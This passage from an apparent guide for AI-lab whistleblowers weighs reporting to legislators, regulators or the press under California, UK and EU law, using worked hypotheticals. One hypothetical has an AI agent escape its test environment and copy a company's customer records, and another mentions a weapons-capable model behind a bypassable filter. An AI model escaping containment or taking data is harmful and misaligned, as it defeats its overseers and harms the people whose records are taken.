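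Section 43H has no waiting period, but the act doesn't define "exceptionally serious". A model likely to help kill many people would seem to qualify. A tribunal would also consider whom the employee told. She could probably defend telling a specialist reporter who agreed to leave out hazardous details more easily than posting on X.

### Telling a legislator

A legislator can question a company publicly at an insider's prompting and still keep the insider's name secret. In April 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley asked Meta whether it had removed restrictive provisions from its severance, non-disparagement and other employment agreements (Grassley (2025)). He also asked, as he had asked OpenAI the year before, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities.

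This confidentiality depends largely on the discretion of the legislator's staff. The letter about OpenAI's exit agreements reached The Washington Post within two weeks, apparently through Congress. Before handing anything over, an insider should ask who will see it and whether the office will warn her before quoting it.

California law may not protect her if she reports to a single member of Congress, so a committee that has already opened an inquiry is a safer recipient. A committee can also usually issue subpoenas, which a member of the minority party cannot do alone.

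### Arguments for waiting and for going public

Hazardous technical details should not be published, but a public warning rarely needs them. An insider can say what danger a test revealed, when it was found, and that managers went ahead anyway. The company may then call her account confused, as OpenAI's chief scientist did with the story about Astra. Her response is stronger if an authority already has her full account and can check it.

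Publicity can also spoil an investigation. Managers who learn of an investigation early can agree on a story or delete records that nobody has yet ordered them to keep. Publicity can also be unfair to people who turn out to be innocent, and the EU directive requires authorities to protect their identities while an investigation lasts. These objections are much weaker once a company has received a subpoena, because it then knows what investigators want. The employee's lawyer can ask the investigators whether publicity would still do harm, and until when.

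Going public makes more sense when no authority has jurisdiction, because voters and legislators cannot fix a gap in the law if only the company knows about it. But a private briefing to a legislator may achieve the same thing, and an employee should usually try that first.

Insiders also doubt that officials would understand them. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, by Ganz and Koch, reports that in a survey by AIWI, every respondent from the frontier labs was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch founded AIWI, and the article doesn't give the number of respondents. Worried staff are also probably more likely to answer such a survey. An insider can partly get around the problem by choosing evidence that takes no expertise to understand, such as an email in which a manager cancels a promised test.

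The hardest case is when the authority doesn't reply. Silence from an American agency is weak evidence that it isn't acting, so an insider outside the EU has to set her own deadline. The deadline should depend on when the harm might happen and on something she can observe.

### An unlawful contract term

A lab offers a departing researcher in San Francisco three months' pay if she signs an agreement. One clause requires her to get the lab's consent before giving information to any government agency.

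She should report first to the SEC, which can fine the company under Rule 21F-17, and send it the agreement before she argues with human resources. The clause itself is the evidence, and publishing it later would endanger nobody. She shouldn't treat the SEC's silence as failure, since the Foot Locker case took about two years. A better sign of failure is that the company is still giving departing employees the same clause after six months, or has threatened to enforce it against someone.

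She can then send a copy to a legislator such as Grassley, with her name removed. Going to the press might be faster, as Vox's reporting on OpenAI was, but California's whistleblower statutes don't protect her for giving the agreement to a reporter.

Whether a staff member has signed a non-disparagement agreement matters a great deal if she combines a confidential report with publicity. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, signed a severance deal with a non-disparagement clause. When she published a critical memoir in 2025, Meta went to an arbitrator to try to block it. She sued in June 2026, alleging that Meta was using the clause to silence her and punishing her for reporting misconduct to federal regulators, according to Engadget's *'Careless People' author accuses Meta of 'punishing' whistleblower*. Meta has called the book false and defamatory.

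Researchers in Europe have more protection from such clauses. Section 43J limits them in Britain, and Article 24 of the EU directive stops employers from using contracts to remove the rights the directive gives.

### A serious incident below SB 53's threshold

An AI agent escapes a lab's test environment and copies customer records from a software company in Ohio. Nobody is hurt. The lab decides that SB 53 doesn't require a report, and it doesn't tell the software company either.

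The lab may be right about SB 53, so an engineer who knows about the incident should start with California's attorney general, who can demand documents and sue under consumer law, rather than Cal OES. Section 1102.5 protects her if she reasonably believes that the break-in, or the lab's silence about it, was illegal. LawAI notes that if she calls the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, his office is supposed to refer her call to the appropriate authority. She may want to warn the software company herself, but California's statutes wouldn't protect her for telling a private business.

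The attorney general has no known duty to reply. After two months, the employee might check whether the software company has learned of the theft and whether the lab has restarted the test with the same fault. If nothing has changed, her lawyer should ask the attorney general's office whether it is still working on the case.

If it isn't, she can write to Ohio's attorney general, to the FTC or to a legislative committee with an open inquiry. Section 1102.5 covers reports to all three. Going to a reporter would be her last resort, and she should not tell the reporter how the agent escaped.

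### A dangerous capability that breaks no law

A lab's tests show that an unreleased model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. Managers plan to release it in six weeks with a filter that one safety researcher thinks is easy to bypass. The lab's published framework does not forbid the release.

If she is a covered employee in California, CAISI is the best place for her to report first. Section 1107.1 would probably protect her for that report if she reasonably believes that the danger reaches SB 53's catastrophic threshold. CAISI's staff can judge the claim, and its parent department has taken a model offline before. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. She should still send the attorney general a copy, because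 the company would be breaking SB 53 if its public statements about its filter are misleading.

CAISI has no known channel for staff reports, so her lawyer should deliver the report and ask for confirmation. A colleague who isn't a covered employee could ask her to make the report, since section 1107.1 wouldn't protect him. People at outside evaluators are in a worse position. Ganz and Koch write that legislators cut protections for these workers from SB 53 at the last minute, and non-disclosure agreements can forbid them even to warn a regulator.

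If nobody from the government has contacted the testing team three weeks before the release date, the employee who filed the report should assume it has failed. She should then see a legislator in person, preferably one on a committee already examining AI. A senator can call the Commerce Secretary the same day, and the June restriction on Anthropic's models showed how fast officials can act once a warning reaches the right person.

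If that fails too, she can tell the public that the test took place and what it showed, without describing the chemistry. In California she would have no whistleblower protection for this, and the company could dismiss her and sue her for breach of confidence. In London she could rely on section 43H if a tribunal agreed that the danger was exceptionally serious. In Paris she would have to show a breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose, and could then use Article 15's exception for imminent danger instead of waiting three months.
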